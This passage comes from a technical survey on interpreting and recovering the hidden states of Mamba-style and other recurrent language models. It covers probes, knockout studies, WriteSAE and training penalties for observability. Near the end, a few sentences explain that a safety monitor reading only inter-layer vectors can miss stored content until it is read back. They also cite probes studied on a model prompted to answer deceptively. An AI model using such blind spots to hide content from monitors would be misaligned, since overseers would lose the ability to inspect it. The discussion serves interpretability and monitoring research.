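Researchers can still read the states of a particular model, because the weight file fixes the coordinates and a probe trained in them keeps working on that model. If someone changes the coordinates, replacing the probe's weights w with Vᵀw gives the same scores. But the results depend on the choice of coordinates when a researcher gives a meaning to one coordinate, compares the states of two separately trained models, or ranks directions by their length. *Pretty Linear Liars* gives some reason to penalise large probe weights, but the effect of that penalty also depends on the coordinates, because the same probe can have small weights in one set and large weights in another.

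Researchers could try to avoid the problem by looking only at quantities that don't depend on the coordinates, such as decay rates. Dhor and Chen (2026) take this approach with transformers in *Intrinsic Structure*, treating the layers like steps in time and fitting a linear system to them. They prove that the system's eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates and can be estimated from data. But the corresponding directions were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting the effects of removing parts of a model. They conclude that the structure that can be identified is not the same as the structure people can interpret.

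Mamba has the same difficulty, because a decay rate shows how long a mode keeps its content but not what the content is. Another option is to learn meaningful directions from data, as Young does by training sparse autoencoders on recurrent states. Dhor and Chen point out that in transformers, such methods can find quite different features when the training seed changes.

### Tracing facts without reading the state

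Researchers can also ask which earlier tokens an output depends on, without interpreting the state. In Mamba, the weight C_t A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s links each earlier token s to the readout at token t and is the same in all coordinates. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen weights to zero and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. Zeroing a weight removes token s's contribution from the readout at token t but leaves it in the state, where it can still affect readouts at other tokens.

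In one study, researchers used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models they compared completed correctly. They cut links to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2, cutting the links from the subject, here "Beats Music", consistently lowered the probability of the correct answer, especially in layers somewhat past the middle of the network. Links from the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", mattered in the early layers of GPT-2 but only in the later layers of the Mamba models.

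Endy and colleagues also grouped each layer's features by decay rate. Cutting the subject's links only in the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all features, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. We would expect this if the state has to hold the facts for several tokens before the model uses them. The result suggests that researchers with limited time should start with the slowest-decaying features.

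One result is harder to explain. In Mamba-1, when researchers stopped the last token from contributing to its own readout in the final layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Cutting a link this way puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so a change in probability doesn't always mean that the link carried the missing fact.

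Endy and colleagues point out that their method doesn't identify what information passes through a link. Probes and lenses can identify information without showing that the model uses it, so it would help to use both approaches on the same prompt. In the Space Needle example, researchers could cut the links from "Needle" to the last token in the layers where the state shows "Seattle". If the model then stopped answering "Canada" while "Seattle" stayed readable in those layers, that would be evidence that the answer depends on information that "Needle" added to the state there.

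## Does state content that the outputs do not show matter?

A probe can find information in the hidden state that the model stores but never uses. For a single layer, observability identifies this unused information exactly. Changing the state along a direction in the unobservable subspace never changes the layer's readout, so it can't change anything later in the network. If a probe reads its answer from such a direction, the model isn't using what the probe found there.

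### A perfect probe on an unread direction

Suppose one row of a Mamba-2 state has two numbers, and each keeps 90 percent of its value at every token. The layer reads a product review and writes the reviewer's opinion into the first number and the language into the second, which ends at 1 for French and −1 for English. Every read vector is (1, 0). A favourable French review leaves the row at (2, 1), and a favourable English one at (2, −1). A probe with weights (0, 1) identifies the language every time. But if no new input arrives, both rows produce the outputs 1.8, 1.62 and so on, and changing the 1 to −1 by hand affects none of them.

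The model might still use the language, because it could have stored another copy in a different layer. The example shows only that the second number has no influence.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between storage and use in bits. For a value V that the prompt determines, the available information is the mutual information between V and the model's internal vector, and the used information is the mutual information between V and the model's answer. The used information can't exceed the available information, because the model computes its answer from the vector. If half the reviews in the example are French, the row has 1 bit of available information about the language, and the readouts use none of it. A probe gives a lower bound on the available information, so if the probe's answers carry more information about V than the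 model's answers do, some of the available information is unused.

### Unused information in trained networks

Karim and colleagues tested this on transformers. In each prompt, they assigned one word to a first key and another to a second key, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong word. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer's vector still identified the right word 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

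This isn't strictly a failure of observability, because the final vector feeds almost directly into the vocabulary scores, which depend on practically every direction in it. The vector's information about the right word affects the scores, but a wrong word scores higher, so the information is missing only from the text output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case closer to the example. They trained a vision transformer to count shapes. It keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector, from which it predicts the count. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained shapes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy. Yet replacing those patches' vectors with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the prediction. After the last layer, such a replacement can't change the prediction, because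 the classifier uses only the summary vector.

In the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the count poorly from a shape's vector, yet copying one such vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the prediction from 1 to 2. A probe's failure is therefore not good evidence that the model doesn't use a vector.

In most real cases, a model partly uses the information in its internal state. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B while prompts told the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features mattered to both the probe and the model's answer, and removing these flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the True/False answers. Removing the same number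 of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Yet the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared features did.

The 6 percent figure may be low partly because some features were rarely active, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account in choosing features, the share of flipped answers rose to 17.6 percent. The state-reduction studies had the same difficulty telling empty state directions from unread ones.

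A wrong answer can also mean that the information never entered the state properly. This was the main problem in Yarden and colleagues' phonebook task, where larger step sizes at the target number restored the answer. Copying the target tokens' entire representations from the flagged prompt, which changes the write and read vectors as well as the step sizes, helped about as much as copying the step sizes alone.

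### Interventions can mislead too

Researchers usually check whether a model uses what a probe finds by copying part of a state from one run to another, but this can make an unread direction look important. In the review example, suppose a researcher starts with the English row (2, −1) and copies in the French row's value along the direction (1, 1). This raises the sum of the two numbers from 1 to 3 and keeps their difference at 3, so the row becomes (3, 0). The next output rises from 1.8 to 2.7, which suggests that the direction carries the language and that the model uses it. Copying the whole French row, (2, 1), would have left the output at 1.8.

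The direction (1, 1) combines two numbers, of which only one distinguishes the languages and only the other affects the output. *Parasite Features* (2026) credits Makelov and colleagues (2024) with identifying this kind of illusion. It argues that the distinguishing direction can encode a real feature that the model isn't using in the current task, so the direction need not be permanently unreadable.

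In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing such tests with copying the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the example, copying along (1, −1) instead gives the row (1, 0) and lowers the next output by 0.9, which cancels the rise of 0.9 from copying along (1, 1). They also tested a common method that searches for the direction with the desired effect on the output. At most of the places they examined inside transformers, copying along the direction it found had a larger effect than copying the whole state, even at some places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

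It is easy to test whether copying a recurrent layer's entire hidden state changes the output, because the state is a single block of numbers that a program can save and load. If the output doesn't change, a large effect from copying one direction is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

### "Not read here" and "cannot be read"

In S4, a direction that is unobservable on one text is unobservable on all texts, but in Mamba a later token may make it observable. If the next read vector in the review example is (0, 1), the output is 0.9 for the French review and −0.9 for the English one. Perhaps the read vector takes this value only when the prompt asks for a translation.

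Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a definition that makes the distinction precise. Let ψ be everything the network computes after a certain point, and let X be a set of internal vectors at that point. The behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

These are the changes that make no difference to anything in X. Grant and colleagues extend the definition to different contexts and call a change dormant if it has no effect in some contexts but has an effect in others. A direction is "not read here" if it has no effect in the contexts tested, and "cannot be read" if it has no effect in any context. Grant and colleagues note that checking every context is infeasible.

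We often don't need to check every context to tell whether the readout of one Mamba-2 layer permanently misses some direction of the state. A direction can never be read only if it is perpendicular to every read vector the layer can produce. The read vectors have 128 dimensions, so finding 128 linearly independent ones shows that no direction is permanently unreadable. In the first layer, a researcher could calculate the read vector for each token in the vocabulary, and 50,000 tokens will almost certainly give vectors that span all 128 dimensions. Higher layers have far more possible inputs, but the same test works with read vectors collected from any sample of texts.

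Permanently unreadable content is therefore probably rare in Mamba-2, at least at the readout. It is harder to tell whether a matching token will arrive before the content fades, and whether the gate and later layers will then pass the content on. Testing can only put an upper limit on how often content is read. If a direction in the state is not noticeably read in any of 1,000 randomly chosen texts, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it is noticeably read in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar texts. This gives no protection against someone who searches for a prompt that makes the model read it.

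Content that is rarely read from the state can still be important, as in the recall tests of Shang and colleagues. Before calling stored content irrelevant, a researcher should look for tokens whose read vectors match it and test those tokens directly.

### What someone sees between the layers

Many interpretability methods examine only the vectors that one layer passes to the next. These vectors show stored content when the layer reads it, which may be long after the layer wrote it. If a head stores a name at token 100 and no read vector matches it until token 1,100, that head's outputs contain no trace of the name for the 999 tokens in between.

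A researcher has an earlier chance to see state content that the outputs don't show, because the information it was computed from was in the vectors passed between layers when the layer wrote to its state. But those vectors also contain a lot that the layer won't keep. If the content came from a saved state or a direct edit, the researcher had no earlier chance to see it in the current session.

This limits a safety monitor that sees only the vectors between layers. If the monitor misses the content when the layer writes it to the state, its next chance comes when the layer reads the content back, and by then the content can already affect the next token. A monitor with access to the state could check for the content at any time in between.

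Young points out that most earlier dictionary methods for recurrent models analyse the vectors a layer produces, not the matrix it stores. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, for example, multiplies selected layer activations in Mamba-family models by a constant and reports an average improvement of 8.27 percent across five models and six benchmarks. Such methods can help change behaviour, but they can't detect content that the state holds and the outputs don't yet show.

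### Replacing one write at a time

Young's WriteSAE is the most direct test so far of which stored content reaches a recurrent model's output, because it edits the state itself. Each write in Gated DeltaNet, β v kᵀ, is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its rows are multiples of the same vector. WriteSAE learns a dictionary whose elements have the same form, u wᵀ, so one element can replace one write. In the Qwen model's 128-by-128 state, an element needs 256 numbers, while a full matrix would need 16,384.

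To test an element, Young finds a token where that element is the most active, removes the model's own write there, inserts the element at its measured strength, and lets the model continue. One comparison run only deletes the write, and another inserts a random element at the same strength. The table gives the median KL divergence from the unmodified model's next-token probabilities. A divergence of zero means the probabilities did not change.

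| Model and layer | Positions | Learned element | Write deleted | Random element | Element better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The element did better than deletion at 92.4 percent of the 4,851 positions in the Qwen model, so the elements capture something about each write that later computation uses. But doing better than deletion is a weak test, and in layers 1 and 17 the typical divergence with the element is still about 70 percent of the divergence with deletion.

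The ordering of the three conditions is better supported than the absolute sizes, which are also hard to reconcile with Young's other results. When Young deleted the writes wherever any of 222 elements was active in one layer-9 head, the model's loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. For individual elements in that group, Young reports median divergences below 0.001.

### The observability map for a single edit

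Young also gives a formula for how an edit changes the score of a possible next token. It follows from the equations used earlier to recover a starting state. Suppose we add ε u wᵀ to the state at token s. Since the later writes cancel, as before, the readout of this head at token t changes by

ε u wᵀ M_{s+1} ⋯ M_t q_t,  with M_r = α_r (I − β_r k_r k_rᵀ)

where q_t is the read vector. This is the observability map, which carries a state forward through the transitions and reads it, applied to the edit instead of to an unknown starting state. If w is nearly perpendicular to the write vectors in between, only the decay remains. Comparing the result with the token's output embedding, the vector the model uses to score that token, gives

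change in score ≈ ε (α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t) (w · q_t) (u · e)

where e is the output embedding translated into the head's coordinates. (Young's equations mix two layouts of the state matrix, so this version follows the layout used for Gated DeltaNet above.) For an edit of size 1, four tokens that each keep 90 percent, a read match of 0.5 and an embedding match of 2 raise the score by about 0.66. If the read match is zero, the edit doesn't affect the score at that token, however much content it added.

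Young reports that the formula explains the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, the product of the α values is replaced with a factor fitted by least squares, separately for each combination of prompt, element and token scored. This fitted factor also accounts for whatever the later layers do to the edit. Because it is fitted separately for each combination, a high R² is only weak evidence that the formula's three factors predict the size of an effect in advance.

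The evidence about its direction is better. In 10,000 trials, the sign of the score change always agreed with the sign of w · q_t. In another 2,000 trials, Young chose edits to raise the scores of particular tokens, and the formula predicted the sign correctly in 84.6 percent of them. The sizes it predicted had a correlation of only 0.16 with the measured changes.

The results of one experiment resemble the difference between state content that the layer reads and content that it doesn't. At 150 positions where a certain element was active, removing it lowered the log probability of its preferred token by a median of 0.116. Adding the same element at 150 positions where it was normally inactive had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength. The preferred token typically ranked around 68,000th before the removal and 77,000th afterwards, so the change was detectable in the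 scores but not in the text.

Larger edits did change the text. Young wrote a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. Tokens that had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third before. Tokens that started below about 17,000th place never appeared, although many rose by thousands of places.

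### Where WriteSAE fails

On Mamba-2, the formula's R² was −0.07, which is worse than always predicting the average change. Young attributes this to Mamba-2's different gating and treats its writes as diagonal. But in Dao and Gu's equations, a Mamba-2 write is x_t B_tᵀ, which also has rank one, and each head has a single decay number. The effect of an edit on the readout is therefore exactly the decay times the match with the read vector, with no selective erasure to approximate. The failure may instead come from the form of the dictionary elements or from what happens after the readout. The formula also failed in a layer of Qwen3.5-4B, with an R² of −0.05, and since that model uses the same kind of layer as the smaller Qwen, different gating can't explain both failures.

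The replacement test failed in that larger model too. The elements did better than deletion at 48 percent of 600 positions, which is no better than chance, even though this dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's dictionary did. Training for reconstruction pushes a dictionary to describe everything in the state, whether or not the model reads it. Young suggests training the elements to match the writes instead. Another option would be to weight reconstruction errors by the observability Gramian, so that errors in directions that barely affect the outputs would add little to the loss.

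However, matching the writes may not be enough. In a plain DeltaNet model, which has no general decay, the best elements matched individual writes almost perfectly (median cosine 0.997) but beat deletion at only 48 percent of positions. Young's explanation is that without decay, the state depends mostly on its accumulated history, so a single write matters less.

The dictionary elements also changed when Young retrained with a different random seed. Fewer than 1 percent had a close counterpart in another run, although the two broad classes Young identified had similar numbers of elements across runs. An element that passes the replacement test can still reflect only one of many ways to divide up what the model writes, so its apparent meaning needs checking against dictionaries from other runs.

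## Can a model be trained so that its state is recoverable?

WriteSAE and the other tools described so far work on models that are already trained. Two papers instead try to make state-space layers observable from the start. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues* (Gracyk, 2025) adds penalties to the training objective. *Sparse Mamba* (Hamdan, Pan and Cetin, 2024) fixes the form of the matrices so that the layer always passes the rank test.

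### Penalties for low rank

Most of Gracyk's penalties have the form max(0, c − q), where c is a small positive constant and q is a quantity that is zero when the layer is unobservable. Training reduces the penalty by raising q, and the penalty is zero once q reaches c.

The most direct choice for q is the determinant of OᵀO, which is zero exactly when O lacks full column rank. For a state of n numbers and m outputs per step, Gracyk estimates that computing it takes about n⁴ operations for the powers of A, plus n³m² for the product.

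The penalty can also be based on the Hautus form of the eigenvector test, using the determinant of (A − λI)ᵀ(A − λI) + CᵀC for each eigenvalue λ of A. In the two-mode layer with decay factors 0.9 and 0.5 and C = (1, 1), this determinant is 0.16 for both eigenvalues. With decay factors of 0.9 and 0.899 it is one millionth, and with equal factors it is zero. Computing n determinants at about n³ operations each again takes about n⁴ operations.

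The added computation is small for the layers that language models use. A Mamba channel has 16 modes, so n⁴ is about 66,000. Across all 36,864 channels of the 130-million-parameter model, this adds 2.4 billion operations to a training update that already takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ if it covers half a million tokens. When A is diagonal, the closed formula in Chahine and colleagues' training penalty gives the Gramian without computing powers of A.

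More seriously, the determinant is a poor measure of how well an observer can recover the state. It is the product of the eigenvalues of OᵀO, so eigenvalues of 100 and 0.0001 give the same determinant as two eigenvalues of 0.1. Yet recovery multiplies output errors by 100 in the worst direction in the first case, and by about 3 in the second. Training can also raise the determinant by making C larger. Doubling C multiplies the determinant by 4ⁿ, or about 4 billion for 16 modes, and the next matrix in the network can undo the doubling. If the output errors come from rounding, they double too, so recovery is no more accurate.

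### Checking one set of eigenvectors

A cheaper penalty computes n eigenvectors of A and requires C to map each one to a vector of some minimum length. An earlier version of Gracyk's paper treated this check as equivalent to the full eigenvector test. The revised version gives a counterexample in which A is the identity matrix and C has two rows and three columns. For instance, let

C = [1 0 1; 0 1 1]

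Software normally returns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as the eigenvectors of the identity. C maps them to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the check passes. But O is three copies of C, so its rank is 2, and adding (1, 1, −1) to the state never changes an output.

Gracyk's conclusion that the eigenvector condition is necessary but not sufficient holds when only one chosen set of eigenvectors is checked. Checking every eigenvector detects the failure in the identity example, because (1, 1, −1) is also an eigenvector of the identity. When the eigenvalues all differ, each eigenvector is fixed apart from its scale, so checking one set is enough. A penalty that keeps the eigenvalues apart therefore makes the simpler check sufficient.

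### Pushing A towards a permutation

Gracyk's cheapest penalty costs about 2n² operations if the model stores A as eigenvalues and eigenvectors. It pushes A towards a permutation matrix, which moves the numbers in the state to new positions without changing them. A three-number example shows why this could help:

A = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0],  C = (1, 0, 0)

At each step, A moves the next number into the position that C reads, so the first three outputs are the three numbers in the state. O is therefore the identity matrix, which has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible.

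A permutation matrix doesn't make a layer observable for every C. If a similar four-number layer has C = (1, 0, 1, 0), the outputs alternate between h_1 + h_3 and h_2 + h_4, and the observer can never separate h_1 from h_3 or h_2 from h_4. Gracyk adds a condition on C meant to exclude such cases. Gracyk also proves that a matrix close enough to a suitable permutation still gives an observable layer, so training doesn't have to produce an exact permutation.

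The eigenvalues of these shifting matrices are the roots of unity, complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The penalty measures how far A's eigenvalues are from evenly spaced targets, and how far each row and column is from summing to 1. The two requirements conflict because Gracyk places the targets on a circle of radius 1/√n. If every row sums to 1, A maps the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to itself, so 1 is an eigenvalue. With n = 4, the target nearest to 1 is 0.5, so the penalty cannot reach zero.

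The permutation would also remove much of what makes the layer useful. If the discrete-time matrix is a permutation, the state never decays, and inputs that arrive n steps apart add up in the same positions. If the permutation is instead the continuous-time matrix A, its eigenvalue of 1 makes a mode grow 22,000 times larger in 100 steps at a step size of 0.1. Mamba's A has negative real entries on its diagonal, so it can't come close to a permutation matrix. Gracyk acknowledges that the permutation condition is the most restrictive one.

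### Conditions on the Fourier transform

S4 uses a Fourier transform to compute its weights during training, and Gracyk derives conditions for S4-style layers in the same terms. Over L outputs, the transform of the observability matrix at frequency j is

F_j = Σ_k ω_jᵏ C Aᵏ,  with ω_j = exp(−2πij/L) and k = 0, …, L−1

where A is the step-by-step matrix. If V contains its eigenvectors, F_j equals C V Ψ_j V⁻¹. Here Ψ_j is diagonal, with the entry (1 − zᴸ)/(1 − ω_j z) for each decay factor z. The penalty keeps these entries different between modes and between frequencies, at a cost of about n³. The idea is that a state which has no effect at one frequency will then usually have an effect at another. This isn't certain, so the theorems promise observability only "with high probability".

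The revised paper also proves that a state has no effect on the outputs at any frequency exactly when it has no effect at any of the L steps, so the Fourier transform neither creates nor removes unobservable directions. With two outputs, for example, the transform gives their sum and their difference. Outputs of 3 and 2.3 become 5.3 and 0.7, and half the sum and half the difference of these give back the originals. The transform also multiplies every length by the same factor, √L, which leaves the condition number unchanged. Working with frequencies is therefore a different way to compute a penalty, but it doesn't make the state any easier to recover.

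One term in this penalty spreads the eigenvalues' directions around the complex plane, which Gracyk found useful in experiments, and it may help here for a different reason. When all the eigenvalues are negative real numbers, as in Mamba, their directions coincide and the term is as large as it can be. Reducing it would push the layer towards oscillating modes, which are much easier to separate, as the S4D-Lin results showed.

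### The condition for Mamba

For Mamba, Gracyk proves that a layer is observable if A's eigenvalues are all different and the first row of CV contains no zeros. This is the Vandermonde condition from earlier, applied to the first output alone. The penalty keeps the eigenvalues at least a chosen distance apart and every entry of that row at least a chosen distance from zero. Finding the eigenvectors V takes about n³ operations in general and none when A is already diagonal.

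A penalty of zero guarantees full rank but not accurate recovery. In the earlier channel with decay rates 1 to 16, the eigenvalues are at least 1 apart and every entry of C is 1, so the penalty is zero for any constants up to 1. Yet recovering that channel's state can multiply errors by 3 × 10¹¹.

Gracyk's last construction builds A and B from shared smaller matrices, which saves parameters and reduces the computation needed for powers of A. Its theorems are about whether training converges and don't show that the resulting layer is observable, which would also depend on C.

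### What Gracyk tested

The experiments use random matrices and small models trained on sine waves. None uses a trained language model.

| Test | State size n | Outputs per step m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a Fourier penalty | 400 | 250 | Penalty reached zero |
| Trained eigenvalues compared with random ones | 40 | 25 | Trained ones varied more in which states had no effect at each frequency |
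| Fifty random choices of C and V | 100 | 50 | Full rank every time |
| Condition for Mamba, small case | 3 | 2 | O had full column rank |
| Condition for Mamba, larger case | 15 | 10 | Determinant rose, then levelled off |

In all of these tests, two steps of output contain at least as many numbers as the state. A Mamba channel needs 16 steps, and most of the difficulty in recovering its state comes from combining so many. The experiments also measure ranks, determinants and training losses, but not the error in a recovered state.

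In another comparison, with n = 30 and m = 20, the Fourier matrices hid different states from one another much more often than the ordinary powers of A did. But Gracyk notes that small eigenvalues become almost zero when raised to high powers, so an observable layer can fail the numerical test.

### A fixed C in a model that changes it

Gracyk's theorems treat C as one fixed matrix, whereas Mamba computes a new read vector for every token. A layer can therefore satisfy the condition at each token and still fail across a window of several tokens. The earlier two-mode layer, with read vectors (1, 1) and then (0.98, 0.99), is an example.

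The mismatch is worse in Mamba-2. Each head has only one decay factor, so training can't satisfy the distinct-eigenvalue condition. Observability depends instead on how much the read vectors vary, which the penalty doesn't measure.

*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* describes a similar gap for stability. When a system switches between matrices, its state can grow without bound even if each matrix is stable on its own. Mamba avoids this problem because its transitions are diagonal and every decay factor is below 1, but it has no comparable protection against losing observability.

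### Sparse Mamba's canonical form

Hamdan and colleagues use a standard arrangement from control theory called observable canonical form. For a state of three numbers it is

A = [0 0 −a_0; 1 0 −a_1; 0 1 −a_2],  C = (0, 0, 1)

Training can choose the three coefficients and the write vector B. Multiplying out gives

O = [0 0 1; 0 1 −a_2; 1 −a_2 a_2² − a_1]

The determinant is −1 whatever the coefficients are, so the layer always passes the rank test. The first output is the third number in the state. The second output then gives the second number, since the observer knows a_2, and the third output gives the first number.

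For a fixed layer with one output, the canonical form doesn't restrict what the layer can compute when its state starts at zero, because every observable layer has an equivalent in that form. This includes any diagonal layer with distinct decay factors and no zeros in C. Almost every diagonal layer meets those conditions, so the guarantee of observability adds little. The form also doesn't ensure that the state decays. If a_0 and a_1 are zero and a_2 is −1.1, the layer is observable, but one mode grows by 10 percent at every step.

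Recovery can still be inaccurate. For a state of 16 numbers, the first number is a weighted sum of the first 16 outputs, and the weights are the coefficients of A. If the modes have decay rates 1 to 16 and the step size is 0.001, the largest weight is about 12,000. If only the slowest mode is nonzero and the first output is 1, the first number in the state is about −0.87, but an error of 0.0001 in a single output can change its recovered value by 1.2.

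Hamdan and colleagues don't explain how the fixed C is compatible with Mamba's token-dependent read vectors. They trained models of about 64 million parameters for seven epochs on each of four datasets and compared their perplexities at the last epoch. They also tested the controllable canonical form, which fixes B instead of C.

| | Mamba | Observable form | Controllable form |
|---|---|---|---|
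| Perplexity, CodeParrot (code) | 10.46 | 10.05 | 9.89 |
| Perplexity, OpenWebText | 99.25 | 99.37 | 98.54 |
| Perplexity, ArXiv | 70.33 | 72.27 | 69.62 |
| Perplexity, Cosmopedia | 30.50 | 30.12 | 30.02 |
| Parameters | 64,475,648 | 64,352,904 | 64,344,840 |

The observable form performed better than ordinary Mamba on two datasets, where it also trained slightly faster, and worse on the other two, where it trained slightly slower. The 5 percent improvement reported in the paper's abstract comes from the controllable form on CodeParrot, and that form doesn't guarantee observability. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

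The observable form has 0.19 percent fewer parameters than Mamba. Hamdan and colleagues attribute this to its sparse A, which has only n free numbers. However, the A in Gu and Dao's Mamba is diagonal and also has n free numbers per channel, so changing A's form can't by itself reduce the parameter count.

No one seems to have independently replicated the results for Gracyk's penalties or Sparse Mamba. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) restates Sparse Mamba's results and credits it with improving interpretability, but Hamdan and colleagues measured only perplexity, training time and parameter count. Neither they nor Gracyk tested whether the resulting model is any easier for a person to understand or for an interpretability tool to analyze.

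### Removing what the outputs don't show

A layer's state also becomes easier to recover if training removes the state directions that barely affect the layer's outputs. Easier recovery is a side effect of compression methods based on Hankel singular values, and there is better evidence that models stay accurate when compressed this way.

*Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* penalises the sum of the Hankel singular values during training. It builds A from 2 × 2 blocks that rotate and shrink pairs of numbers, so the equations for the Gramians split into many small ones. For a state of size n, computing the Gramians then takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³, whatever the length of the sequence. On a standard set of long-sequence tasks, the trained layers were up to ten times more compressible while staying accurate. In layers trained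 without the penalty, the Hankel singular values declined slowly, so deleting directions from the state reduced accuracy more.

In the coordinates that balanced truncation uses, the condition number of O is the square root of the ratio of the largest Hankel singular value to the smallest. For the two slow modes, with values 73.6 and 1.9, it is about 6, and deleting the second direction reduces it to 1. A researcher would then have fewer numbers to study, all of which would noticeably affect the outputs. But this method applies to time-invariant layers, and a similar penalty on a selective layer might remove the rarely read directions that mattered in the recall tests.

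### What should a better objective measure?

The theory suggests a training objective based on how accurately the state can be recovered on real text, rather than on rank. What follows is an inference from that theory, and no published experiment seems to test it.

The natural starting point is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian W, computed with the transitions and read vectors the model uses on a text. Menezes and Kyrillidis already estimate a simplified version from running text. Applying Hamadouche and Hussain's method to a language model's final scores would also account for the gates and later layers.

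Both teams average over many inputs, which would hide failures to recover the state on individual texts. Suppose the outputs on one text depend only on the first of two state numbers, and the outputs on another depend only on the second. Their Gramians are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). The average, diag(0.5, 0.5), has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.5, even though neither text's outputs reveal the whole state. Training should therefore compute the smallest eigenvalue of each text's Gramian and then average those eigenvalues.

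The objective should also target the current state. Training a model to make its starting state recoverable would slow the decay of that state, and DeltaNet's poor recall on real essays suggests that models need to forget.

Finally, the smallest eigenvalue depends on the state's coordinates, and it counts directions that the model leaves empty. Hamadouche and Hussain point out that observability alone can favour directions that strongly affect the output but that real data rarely activate. Both problems disappear if the objective considers particular weighted sums of the state, such as the scores of useful probes. If Φ is the product of all the transitions in a window, the typical error in a sum w·h of the current state is

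s √(wᵀ Φ W⁻¹ Φᵀ w)

Dividing this by the usual spread of the probe's score across texts gives a number that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A value of 0.1 would mean that the outputs determine the score to within a tenth of that spread.

Even this objective would restrict the model. Selective layers can store content without reading it out until it becomes relevant, which keeps irrelevant material out of the readout. A model trained for recoverability would have to let that content affect its outputs earlier, and later layers would have to ignore it. In return, stored content would stay hidden for less time from a safety monitor that reads only the vectors between layers. To measure both effects, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the objective and one without, then plant a name or number early in a text and compare how soon such a monitor detects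 it and how well each model recalls it.
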